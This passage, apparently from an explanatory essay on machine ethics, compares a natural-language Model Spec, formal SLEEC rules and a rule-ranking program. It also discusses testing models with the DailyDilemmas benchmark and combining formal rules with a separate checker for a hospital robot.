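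The alternative is to leave the specification in ordinary language and train a model to follow it. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. This is almost the opposite of writing a formal specification, where nothing fills in what the writer leaves out.

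| | Model Spec | SLEEC rules | Drechsler and Plump's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any request | Events and measurements the writer lists | Six yes-or-no properties |
| Ambiguity | Readers must interpret values such as "care" | Nested exceptions have had two readings | None in the ranking, but much in deciding whether a property applies |
| Checking | Test the model's responses | Search for conflicts between rules | Compute the ranking of any given actions |

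If Hal asked a model trained on the Model Spec for advice, it could answer even though nobody had written a rule about insulin. But nobody could prove in advance what it would say, so researchers can only test such models. Dennis and colleagues describe one benchmark, DailyDilemmas, which tests models on 1,360 everyday conflicts of values. It compared models' choices with published principles, including an earlier Model Spec, and found that instructions in the system prompt had only a limited effect on which values the models put first. Developers also update their models, so a model with the same name may behave differently a month later. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend recording the version, date and full configuration of every test.

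The two approaches can be combined. A hospital could formalise a few rules that its robot must never break, such as giving no drug without a prescription, and describe its bedside manner in ordinary language. A separate checker could then enforce the formal rules whatever the language model proposed. This works best for rules about facts the hospital already records, such as prescriptions. A formal rule against manipulating patients would need another component to recognise manipulation.
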